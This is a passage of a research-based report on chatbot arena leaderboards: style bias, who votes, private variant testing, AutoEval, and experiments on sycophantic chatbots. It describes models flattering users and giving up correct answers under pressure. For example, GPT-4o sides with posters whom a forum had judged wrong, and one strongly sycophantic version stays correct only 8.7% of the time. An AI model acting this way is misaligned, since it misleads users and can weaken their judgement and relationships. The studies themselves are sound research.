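| Avoidant tone | 11% | 17% | −0.07 |

Strength is useful for describing a whole dataset, but like an arena score, it makes rare traits look unimportant. Replies differed in offensiveness in only 70 of the 10,000 pairs. Voters picked the more offensive reply in about 87% of those pairs, perhaps because they had asked for a rude joke, yet the strength of that preference is only 0.005. Similarly, the −0.02 for less harmful content comes from about 600 pairs in which voters picked the less harmful reply only a third of the time.

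This last figure probably partly reflects voters' dislike of refusals, because a reply that refuses a request usually contains less harmful content than one that complies. It doesn't necessarily show that voters like harm, and some of the refused requests may have been innocent. Replies that refused, asked a question or admitted uncertainty tended to lose on general prompts. But a chatbot talking to a person in crisis may need to decline a question about suicide methods, ask whether the person is safe, or admit that it cannot judge how serious the danger is.

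Voters seem to have a modest preference for sycophancy. When one reply agreed with the user more than the other did, it won about two thirds of the time, and at nearly the same rate when the annotator judged the user to be wrong. Such pairs were uncommon, though, and the more agreeable reply may have won because of qualities that often accompany agreement, such as doing what the user asked. Experiments that change only how much a reply agrees provide better evidence. Friendliness and empathy hardly mattered. Enthusiasm mattered slightly more. When replies differed in enthusiasm, the more enthusiastic one won about 59% of votes, which fits Arena's finding that very positive replies beat neutral ones.

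All of these results depend on the annotator, Gemini. To check its labels, two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs for ten traits without seeing Gemini's answers. Where Gemini and the humans both marked a trait as relevant, they agreed in 95% of cases on verbosity and 89% on structure, but in only 64% on factual correctness, where chance would give 50%. The two humans agreed with each other in 90% of such cases, though they often disagreed about whether confidence was relevant to a pair. The ten traits did not include agreement with the user, empathy or harmful content, so the figures for those rest on Gemini's unchecked labels.

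The annotating model may also have some of the same biases as the voters. It tended to label the same replies as correct, structured, verbose and confident. Longer replies may be more accurate, but Findeis and colleagues note that the model's biases could exaggerate the connection between length and accuracy. The 0.11 for factual correctness is therefore weak evidence that voters reward accuracy itself.

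Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick show how closely a model can match the preferences of Chatbot Arena voters. Meta's experimental version on the arena differed from the one it released to the public. On the same prompts, the arena version was more verbose (strength 0.97), used more bold and italics (0.96) and was more enthusiastic (0.95). A strength near 1 means the arena version had more of the trait in almost every pair of responses. The arena version fell in the ranking when Arena controlled for tone and emoji.

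### How other raters compare

Experts also prefer long and structured replies, but less strongly than non-experts or AI judges do. In MultiPref, a collection of about 10,000 pairs of replies, two experts, two non-experts and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair. The strength for verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 in the two sets of expert judgements, 0.37 in both non-expert sets and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. For structured formatting, it was 0.22 and 0.23 for experts, 0.25 and 0.26 for non-experts and 0.29 for GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI judges may follow simpler rules of thumb. Experts may also notice merits and errors that none of the 40 traits describe, which would make their choices harder to explain by length.

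The gap is small. Longer answers would still have an advantage in an arena with expert voters, and probably a slightly larger one in an arena with LLM judges.

On harm and warmth, the datasets differ more from each other than experts do from non-experts. The next table compares Arena with MultiPref and PRISM, a set of about 8,000 conversations centred on controversial and value-laden topics.

| Strength of the preference for | Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
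|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Friendly tone | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Empathy | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Agreement with the user | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Ethical considerations | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Less harmful content | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Where two replies differed in harmful content, raters chose the less harmful one about two thirds of the time in MultiPref and PRISM, and one third of the time on Arena. The cause is unclear because the datasets differ in their prompts, models and raters. But the results show that people do not always dislike safer replies, so a preference measured on Arena's mix of prompts may not hold for messages about distress.

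### Whether length misleads voters or signals a better answer

Suppose model A's replies are a standard deviation longer than model B's and A leads by 50 points. With Arena's 2024 weight for length, style control removes 43 points and leaves a lead of 7. The same votes could come from voters who are impressed by length itself or from voters who value the steps and exceptions that A's longer replies cover and B's leave out. In the first case the smaller lead is fairer, but in the second the adjustment removes points that A earned.

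Controlling for which model wrote a reply does not fully separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. A model may write longer replies on subjects it knows well, and those replies would then win more often even if voters didn't care about length. LMSYS gave the example of a worked explanation on a reasoning question, which makes an answer both longer and better.

The French votes support the idea that length often reflects completeness. Extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among replies shorter than the median of 691 tokens, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. People who wanted enough detail but disliked padding would vote this way. But people who were impressed by visible effort might produce a similar pattern, because the same number of extra words is a larger share of a short reply.

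Formatting can help readers too. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar cues improved learning from instructional material on average. A voter who prefers the reply with clear headings may be choosing the one that is easier to use.

The evidence that length misleads voters is less direct. Non-experts favoured long replies more than experts did. Chiang and colleagues found that ordinary voters sometimes overlooked factual errors, and readers who don't check the facts have to judge by what they can see. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and LLM judges compare answers that contained deliberate flaws, and found what they call a concerning bias in the treatment of factual errors. Planting flaws is a better test than searching old votes because the researchers know in advance what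 is wrong with each answer.

If style control removed a pure bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests that have right answers. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this against seven benchmarks using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Models in common | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Fully adjusted |
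|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests combined) | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 10 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

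Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered it on six. None of the changes was large enough to rule out chance, and some of the models that moved furthest on the public leaderboard, including GPT-5.3, had no benchmark scores. The data therefore don't show that adjustment makes a ranking worse, but they also don't support the common assumption that a style-controlled rank is closer to a model's true ability.

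Models that used more formatting had higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60, and the correlation was still 0.46 after the adjustment. This could be because better models format more or because formatting itself leads voters to rate models more highly. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish both rankings and run an experiment that shows voters the same content with formatting randomly added or removed. In 2024, LMSYS announced plans for randomized trials of length and formatting.

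Even clear findings about ordinary prompts might not apply to people in distress. Benchmarks in science, mathematics and programming do not test how a model responds to someone who feels unsafe. A guide to filing taxes is better when it covers every step and exception, but a person in a panic may be unable to read a full page divided into sections. Researchers can use tests designed by clinicians to check separately whether professionals give longer replies better marks.

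Style is also harder to separate from substance when the user is in distress. LMSYS acknowledges that choosing which features to control for is partly a matter of interpretation, and mentions words associated with refusal as a possible addition. Adjusting for warmth is reasonable for most prompts, but for a suicidal user, both the tone of the reply (calm, cheerful or cold) and whether it refuses a dangerous request are part of the help. A ranking that controlled for tone and refusals would leave out some of the differences that matter most for that person's safety.

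## Who votes, what they ask and which models are entered

An arena score, with or without style control, measures voters' preferences between the models that developers entered, on prompts the voters wrote. The voters, prompts and models are not random samples, and probably few of the prompts come from people in distress.

### Who votes

Voters are self-selected, so even a very large group of them may differ from the general public. LMArena reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries in January 2026. Its developers expected to attract mainly language-model enthusiasts and researchers, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 평가의 역설*, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a user base that leans towards software developers. Some people may also vote dishonestly to help or hurt a particular model, so operators screen for suspicious voting.

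The French arena, compar:IA, is meant for the general public, but Termignon and colleagues think that its users are also unusually interested in AI or digital tools. It reaches people largely through schools and public institutions. In 2026, Termignon and colleagues expected more than 1.5 million students to use it through PIX, a national platform for digital skills. The site doesn't require an account or record users' age, education, occupation or location, so nobody can reweight its votes to match the French population or work out how much the ranking would change if other people voted.

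Researchers who recruit a panel know who their raters are. PRISM, the 2024 collection of value-laden conversations discussed above, recruited its participants and surveyed them about their backgrounds. Comparing its results with Arena's can't show how much the results depend on who votes, because the prompts and models differed too. Researchers would have to show the same pairs of replies to different groups to isolate the effect of the voters. Even a panel that matched the population in age, sex and education would include few people in acute distress, and those people might judge a reply differently once they felt better.

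### What they ask

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted the prompts from 135,634 Arena votes cast between April and July 2025. One language model described each prompt in a few words, a program grouped similar descriptions into 400 clusters, and a second language model arranged the clusters into broader categories. The researchers then corrected these categories by hand. About 30% of the prompts concerned software development or AI.

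Many visitors were trying out the models. Over 1,000 prompts contained only a greeting, such as "hi there". Replies to a greeting hardly differ, yet voters picked a winner in 79% of these battles. Another 205 prompts asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a popular test question. Arena sent Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, a separate sample of 197,217 single-message conversations between November 2024 and April 2025. About a fifth of the prompts in that sample were duplicates or near-duplicates. Termignon and colleagues suspect that compar:IA's users also write short, simplified prompts to test models, but did not measure how often.

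The share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The share in Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024.

Neither arena's topic breakdown has a separate figure for mental health or emotional support. The chart by Jung and colleagues includes health and wellness, relationships, psychology and clinical analysis, but a question about vitamins and a message about self-harm could both count as health. On compar:IA, health, wellness and medicine together made up 3.2% of the topic labels. The rates of 1% and 0.1% in the earlier illustrations are therefore assumptions that these data can neither confirm nor rule out.

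Published records may also contain fewer such messages than people send. compar:IA leaves out any conversation in which a program detects personal data, about 5% of the total, and someone who describes a crisis is likely to reveal personal details.

### How ranks change with the subject

The mix of prompts can affect the overall ranking because models rank differently on different subjects. Jung and colleagues measured the rank correlation between each category and the overall ranking. It was above 0.93 for applied engineering and home maintenance, but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models in the dataset reached the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. Some of this variation is probably noise, since each category has far fewer votes than the full dataset, although the researchers adjusted statistically for small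 samples.

Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people give more weight to the categories they care about and see how the ranking changes. It could help someone who wants a chatbot for data analysis, but it has no votes to reweight for messages that nobody sent.

The researchers used the same records to test whether voters can identify the better answer. They selected mathematics prompts with a definite solution, had two language models mark the replies, and kept the 2,143 battles on which both markers agreed. In the 23% of these where one reply was right and the other wrong, people voted for the right one 74% of the time. When both were right, they still picked a winner in 56% of cases. The markers may have made some mistakes, but voters clearly miss errors even in a subject where they could check the answer. A bad reply to someone in distress may be harder to spot, because there is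 no calculation to check.

### When the entered model is not the released one

In April 2025, Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick, but a different version with the same name ranked near the top of Arena's leaderboard. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, Arena described the leaderboard entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules was not what it expected from developers. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the public version to the site and tightened its policy.

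Anyone who chose Maverick because of its rank got a plainer, less wordy chatbot that those voters had not judged.

Smaller mismatches can occur without a special entry. compar:IA at first ran open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, without a system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a chatbot before the user writes anything). Commercial models usually had one. A French model called Chocolatine needed its own system prompt to perform comparably. Termignon and colleagues also warn that some hosting companies may serve compressed versions of a model without disclosing it, and that the people running an arena cannot see what other processing a commercial service adds.

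### Private testing and unequal exposure

The dispute over Maverick drew attention to Arena's practice of letting developers test unreleased models under codenames. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published later that month, examined this practice using records of about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared in few battles.

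For "The Leaderboard Illusion", researchers collected battles from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main arena, another 16 from Meta on the image arena, and none from academic laboratories. These attributions are approximate because a model can be wrong about its maker. Meta's count may not be typical, since it was preparing to release Llama 4 during this period. A developer could test many variants, release the one it preferred and leave the other scores unpublished.

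How often models appeared in battles also varied by developer. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka, the developer with the lowest maximum. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Developers that run their own models for Arena see every prompt the site sends to them, while those whose models run on another company's servers may have to rely on public data or request a 20% sample.

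Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its public code listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. Retiring models can distort the ranking when prompts change. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, model B usually beat model D on the first task and usually lost to it on the second. When D was retired before the second task became common, B's early wins still counted but the later losses never occurred, which changed the final order of the four models. Arena's weighting of the votes cannot make up for battles that never took place. The simulation shows how the distortion arises but does not measure its size on the real leaderboard.

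To estimate how much training on arena data helps a model, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% arena data. They then used GPT-4o to judge each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
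|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge did not improve. Arena data evidently helps a model answer the kinds of prompts that arena users send. A language model judged these comparisons, so it is uncertain whether the data would help as much with human voters.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

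Suppose a developer enters two identical models, and random variation in the votes makes each score either 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal chances. Both scores are too low in one case out of four. In the other three cases, at least one is too high. If the developer always publishes the better score, the average error is

¾ × 10 + ¼ × (−10) = +5 points

Each score is unbiased, but choosing the highest biases the result. With ten identical models, all ten scores would be too low only once in 1,024 tries, so the published score would almost always be 10 points too high.

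Real errors vary in size and roughly follow a bell curve that narrows as votes accumulate. The next table shows the average exaggeration when all the variants are equally good. It assumes decisive votes against equally strong opponents whose scores are already known.

| Identical variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
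| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports larger but inconsistent figures from its own simulation, with about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that such results depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. Arena's simulation, which started from real arena data, put the exaggeration at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. That is close to the 14 points in the table, and would be closer if the table included ties.

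The Cohere researchers also tried this on the live site. Two identical copies of their Aya-Vision-8B model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is statistical noise. This is correct, but a developer who is free to publish only the higher score still benefits from the noise. Two different variants of a larger Aya model scored 38 points apart, which is harder to explain by chance alone.

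New votes reduce the exaggeration because they weren't used to choose the variant. If the rating of the best of 27 variants is 22 points too high after 1,000 votes and the variant then collects 2,000 more, pooling all 3,000 votes cuts the average error to about 7 points, and counting only the new votes removes it.

Variants' scores usually differ partly because voters like some variants more than others and partly because of luck. Suppose the variants' true scores typically differ from the average by 20 points, and the developer picks the best of ten after 1,000 votes each. On average, the winner's measured score will be about 35 points above a typical variant's. About 27 of those points are a real advantage with voters, and the other 8 are luck that more votes would remove.

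In its technical response, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena argues that this real advantage is not a problem, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. This argument holds to the extent that voters' preferences are a good guide to quality. If one variant won because it was more cheerful or more willing to agree, the test would accurately select for that trait, and no number of extra votes on ordinary prompts would show how it treats someone in danger.

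### What Arena disputed and what it changed

Arena also answered the paper's other criticisms. In the table, "fully open" describes models whose makers publish more than the downloadable weights.

| Criticism | Arena's reply | How the accounts compare |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open models receive only about 9% of the data | Open models make up 40.9% if open-weight models count | The paper counts open-weight models separately, at 29.7%. Its two figures add up to about 39%. |
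| A few large companies get preferential access to private testing | Any developer may enter as many variants as capacity allows, and Cohere tested nine in early 2025 | Cohere says that it had tested none before its study. Equal permission need not mean that everyone knew of it. |
| The testing policy was unstated | Arena had published its rules in March 2024 | In the same reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants. |
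| Arena data can improve performance by 112% | The test used 500 fixed prompts and no human votes | Arena is right about the test. The gain in live votes is unknown. |
| Large companies' models appear more often | The best models appear more often, whoever makes them, to give users better replies | Both can be true, and the extra battles still supply extra data. |

In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) argued that Arena's first public response missed the main point. Arena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model that a developer releases, but this policy also hides the unsuccessful variants. Willison wanted each leading model to be listed with the number of variants its developer had tested and their scores.

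Arena has since changed some of its rules. In its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena promises a public list of retired models and reserves at least 20% of battles for pairs of publicly available models. If a developer tests a model anonymously and later releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that launches a model on Arena shortly before its general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can re-evaluate it.

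These rules address random errors and substitutions like the one with Maverick, but they don't stop developers from choosing the variant that voters like best. Developers may still test several variants, and Arena still reports the results to them privately. The researchers had asked for a cap on variants, such as three at a time, and for every score to be published permanently.

### Predicting votes with a trained model

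Private tests used to take days and require thousands of votes. In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which estimates a new model's score before people have voted on it. Arena used millions of its users' votes to train a reward model, a program that gives each reply a number. The Bradley–Terry formula, applied here to single replies instead of whole models, converts the difference between two replies' numbers into the chance that a voter prefers one to the other.

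To score a new model, Arena takes real prompts from the site and another model's replies to them. The new model answers the same prompts, and the reward model estimates the chance that each answer would beat the other model's reply. Arena then combines these artificial votes with human votes on the other models and calculates a score in the usual way. The process takes less than an hour, and Arena labels the score "AutoEval" until people have cast enough votes to replace it.

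In a test on models released after April 2026, when the training data ended, the predicted and human rankings had a correlation above 0.98. For pairs of models more than 10 points apart, AutoEval correctly identified the voters' preferred model in over 90% of cases. Arena also says the reward model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than leading language models used as judges.

Arena suggests using AutoEval to choose the most promising models from a large pool before a full live evaluation. That makes voters' taste much easier to optimise for. A developer could compare hundreds of variants in the time people would need to judge a few, and the table above shows that the best score rises with the number tested. Developers can also use a reward model directly in training, by rewarding a chatbot for replies that get high scores, which gradually moves its style towards what scores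 well. They don't need Arena's own reward model for this, because they can train a similar one on votes that Arena has published or shared with them.

The predictor also makes errors, and heavy optimisation tends to favour variants that benefit from them. If it slightly overrates long replies, for example, the top-scoring variant will often be one that writes long replies. The correlation of 0.98 comes from models that developers had presumably not tuned to AutoEval, so it may not hold for models tuned to it. Later human votes can expose a variant that scores well only on the predictor, but not one that voters prefer for reasons unrelated to safety.

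Because Arena chooses the prompts, it could run AutoEval on a thousand messages from people in distress. AutoEval would then predict which replies Arena's voters would like. Even that prediction would be uncertain if few of the votes in the training data came from such conversations.

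## Experiments on whether people prefer chatbots that agree with them

Arena's vote records show that the more agreeable reply tends to win, but not whether agreement is the reason. To test this, researchers instruct one copy of a language model to agree with people and another not to, randomly assign participants to the two copies, and compare the ratings.

People prefer an agreeable chatbot to one that criticises them or withholds approval, but they don't seem to want an ordinary chatbot to be more agreeable.

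### Agreement or disapproval

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had ruled against the poster, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had sided with them. Participants read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a rewritten one that followed the forum's verdict.

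In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table compares ratings in the sycophantic group with those in the disapproving group.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
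| Quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief of having been right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

The version that *Science* published in March 2026 added a third experiment. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 801 people the same kind of replies and told some participants that a person had written them. The sycophantic replies scored about 15% higher for quality. Participants rated replies higher when they believed a person had written them, but the label made no detectable difference to how much a reply swayed their judgement. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault in the letter, compared with 75% of those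 who had read a disapproving one.

This preference can be roughly converted to arena points. In the live chats, the sycophantic group's quality ratings averaged 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the published margin of error implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of the sycophantic group would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 59% of the time. A model that won 59% of its battles would lead by about 64 arena points.

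The experiments compared the agreeing chatbot with an unusually harsh one. Few advisers would treat everything a person did as unjustified for eight rounds, so the experiments can't show whether participants preferred the agreeing chatbot because they liked the agreement or because they disliked the condemnation. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition. When they tried neutral replies, people often took the replies as agreement.

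### Feeling understood and getting useful advice

Cheng and Lee later worked with a larger team on *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which did include a neutral chatbot. The team ran five studies with 3,075 American adults and registered its plans before collecting the data. All the chatbots used GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone and formatting. The sycophantic version supported the user's views. For the neutral version, GPT-4o wrote a reply without being told to take a side, and a second step removed any remaining validation. Two of the studies also had a challenging version, which looked for flaws in the user's reasoning.

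In one study, which resembled an arena, 500 participants described a personal situation on which they wanted advice and had three exchanges with each of three versions. They saw only the labels Model A, B and C, in random order, and then picked the model they would most like to continue talking to. The sycophantic version got 273 votes (54.6%), when chance would give it a third. From the published test statistic, readers can work out that the other two versions got 125 and 102 votes, but not which came second.

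An arena battle has two options instead of three, so the equivalent win rate depends on whom the third model's supporters would have chosen. If all of them had preferred the remaining rival, the sycophantic version would still have won 54.6% of the votes, a lead of about 32 arena points. If Luce's axiom held, it would win 69% against the stronger rival, a lead of about 136 points, and 73% against the weaker one, a lead of about 171. But people who like to be challenged may also prefer a neutral reply to a flattering one, in which case the true lead would be nearer the bottom of this range.

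Participants' reasons suggest that useful advice was not the main attraction of the sycophantic version. People were about equally likely to say that their choice gave the most useful advice whichever of the three versions they chose, though this doesn't prove that the advice was equally good. Those who chose the sycophantic version were more likely than both other groups to say that their model understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging version to say that theirs was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging version more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

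A separate study of 391 people found the same split in ratings. Each participant discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral version and rated the support it gave. The table shows the sycophantic version's advantage in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| Kind of support | Advantage of the sycophantic version |
|---|---|
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.73 |
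| Emotional support (understanding and care) | 0.54 |
| Certainty about what to do next | 0.39 |
| Information (practical advice, new perspectives) | 0.07 (may be zero) |

The researchers also asked 228 other people what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem. Esteem and emotional support mattered much more to people answering about a close friend or relative than to people answering about an AI system. The sycophantic chatbot therefore excelled at the kinds of support that people said they mainly wanted from other people.

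### What happened over three weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. They assigned each person to one of the three chatbots or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The topics involved choices that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm.

After their conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic version felt better and more understood than those who had talked to the other two. They also rated the conversations as more helpful and were more inclined to follow the advice. They felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, even though it kept no memory of earlier sessions. By the end, they were almost as willing to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. This gap in willingness was 0.37 points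 smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale.

People in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their real social interactions than those in the neutral group, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. They spent as much time with other people, but did not feel better understood by them. In another of the studies, with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation made participants expect that explaining the problem to someone close would take more effort, and they felt less need to talk about it further. These effects were small, between 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Still, a vote at the end of each conversation would have recorded that it was pleasant, but not the change in how people felt about their friends.

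In an additional study of 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. Some of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the chatbot's disapproval making people more contrite, rather than from sycophancy making them less so. But the two teams measured different outcomes, so their results don't directly conflict.

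### Making an ordinary chatbot more agreeable

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one. Each of their 1,510 American participants faced ten of thirty decision problems, such as investing money, choosing how much to give a stranger or estimating a tax bill. Most decisions affected participants' earnings. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes before deciding.

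The ordinary chatbot had instructions that imitated the style of consumer products. The other had the same instructions plus one to help people feel confident in the view they already leaned toward. Both were somewhat sycophantic. The user's initial view was supported by 62% of the considerations that the ordinary chatbot raised, and the extra instruction increased this to 77%.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and chose whether to keep it or switch to a different one for a later task. For a random 1% of participants, one of these choices took effect. Half of the conversations used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2, so the effect of extra agreement could also be compared with the effect of a better model.

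| Outcome | Effect of more sycophancy | Effect of GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, from 1 to 5 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment, from 1 to 5 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Chose the same chatbot again | −1.5 percentage points | +5.3 percentage points |

Extra sycophancy slightly lowered the ratings, and its effect on which chatbot people chose could be due to chance. Switching to the newer model had a larger effect on all three measures. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already be about as agreeable as users want.

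The experiment also tested whether sycophancy distorts decisions. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people who had started out leaning in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, and reduced errors on problems that had a correct answer. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% expected this chatbot to push people further towards their initial leaning. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap hardly changed. Sycophancy evidently reduced the benefit, but an agreeable chatbot could still mention facts and arguments that people had overlooked.

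In this experiment, the choice of chatbot had a small but real consequence, a 1-in-100 chance of affecting a single later conversation. The topics were also impersonal. People have less reason to want approval when they ask about saving or taxes than when they ask about a quarrel with a sister, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects on matters closer to a person's identity.

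### Approval and task results

A similar plateau appears in discussions of opinions. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, and the ordinary version had no special instructions. A mildly sycophantic version validated users but could still raise concerns, and a strongly sycophantic one put agreement ahead of the facts.

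Naveed and Fain first tested how well each version resisted pressure. Each version answered questions about common misconceptions, and a simulated user then argued repeatedly for a wrong answer. All four versions did about equally well on a general knowledge test without such pressure. Next, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, including whether a four-day week should become standard, with one version. Another 198 people each wrote two emails, got feedback from one version and revised their drafts.

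| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective | Improvement in emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – | 0.34 |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 0.24 |

Participants in the discussions rated respect and satisfaction on five-point scales. The objective version scored well below the other three, whose ratings did not differ detectably. People also trusted it about half a point less than the ordinary version. The last column shows the average gain, which another language model judged on a scale from 0 to 5. After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, Naveed and Fain found no detectable difference in the final emails, so the feedback from the chatbot people liked least was about as effective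 as the others'.

The results don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the accuracy scores come from simulated conversations, and the people who rated the chatbots were discussing questions without a correct answer. The objective version may also have seemed colder, since its instructions affected its tone as well as its content. Participants ended up less confident of their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary version. Losing confidence can be a sign of good advice, but it may not be pleasant.

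### When flattery puts people off

Agreement and praise often occur together, but people react to them differently. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people each discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. The chatbot either moved towards the participant's opinion or kept a balanced view, and it either gave many compliments or kept a neutral tone.

Agreement made the chatbot seem more authentic and increased trust when the tone was neutral, but had the opposite effect when combined with compliments. One explanation Sun and Wang consider is that people accept a single friendly signal at face value but suspect a motive when several come together. However, compliments also made the chatbot feel more like a social presence, which increased trust.

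The first experiment by Cheng and colleagues varied tone as well as agreement, with some replies written like a machine and others like a close friend. Sycophancy raised trust in the chatbot's integrity by 0.61 points when the tone was machine-like, but by almost nothing when it was warm. This result was only just statistically significant. Tone had no detectable effect on how much the replies swayed people's view of the conflict.

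Complaints from users fit this pattern. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined people's posts about ChatGPT and found that about 1.3% of the discussions described sycophancy as a problem for trust. One person, annoyed by the constant agreement, wrote, "I can't trust its evaluation." Others, including a mental-health professional, defended the chatbot's affirming approach. People who post about flattery have noticed it, so their posts can't show how many others haven't.

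A chatbot may therefore win votes by agreeing with users in a neutral tone, though it may lose votes if its flattery is obvious. Correcting arena scores for enthusiastic or complimentary language would miss a chatbot that calmly adopts the user's opinion.

### Whether people want honesty

Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which respondents mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted in AI. Yet most participants in the choice study picked the sycophantic version. People might value honesty less in practice than they say, or they might mistake agreement for honesty.

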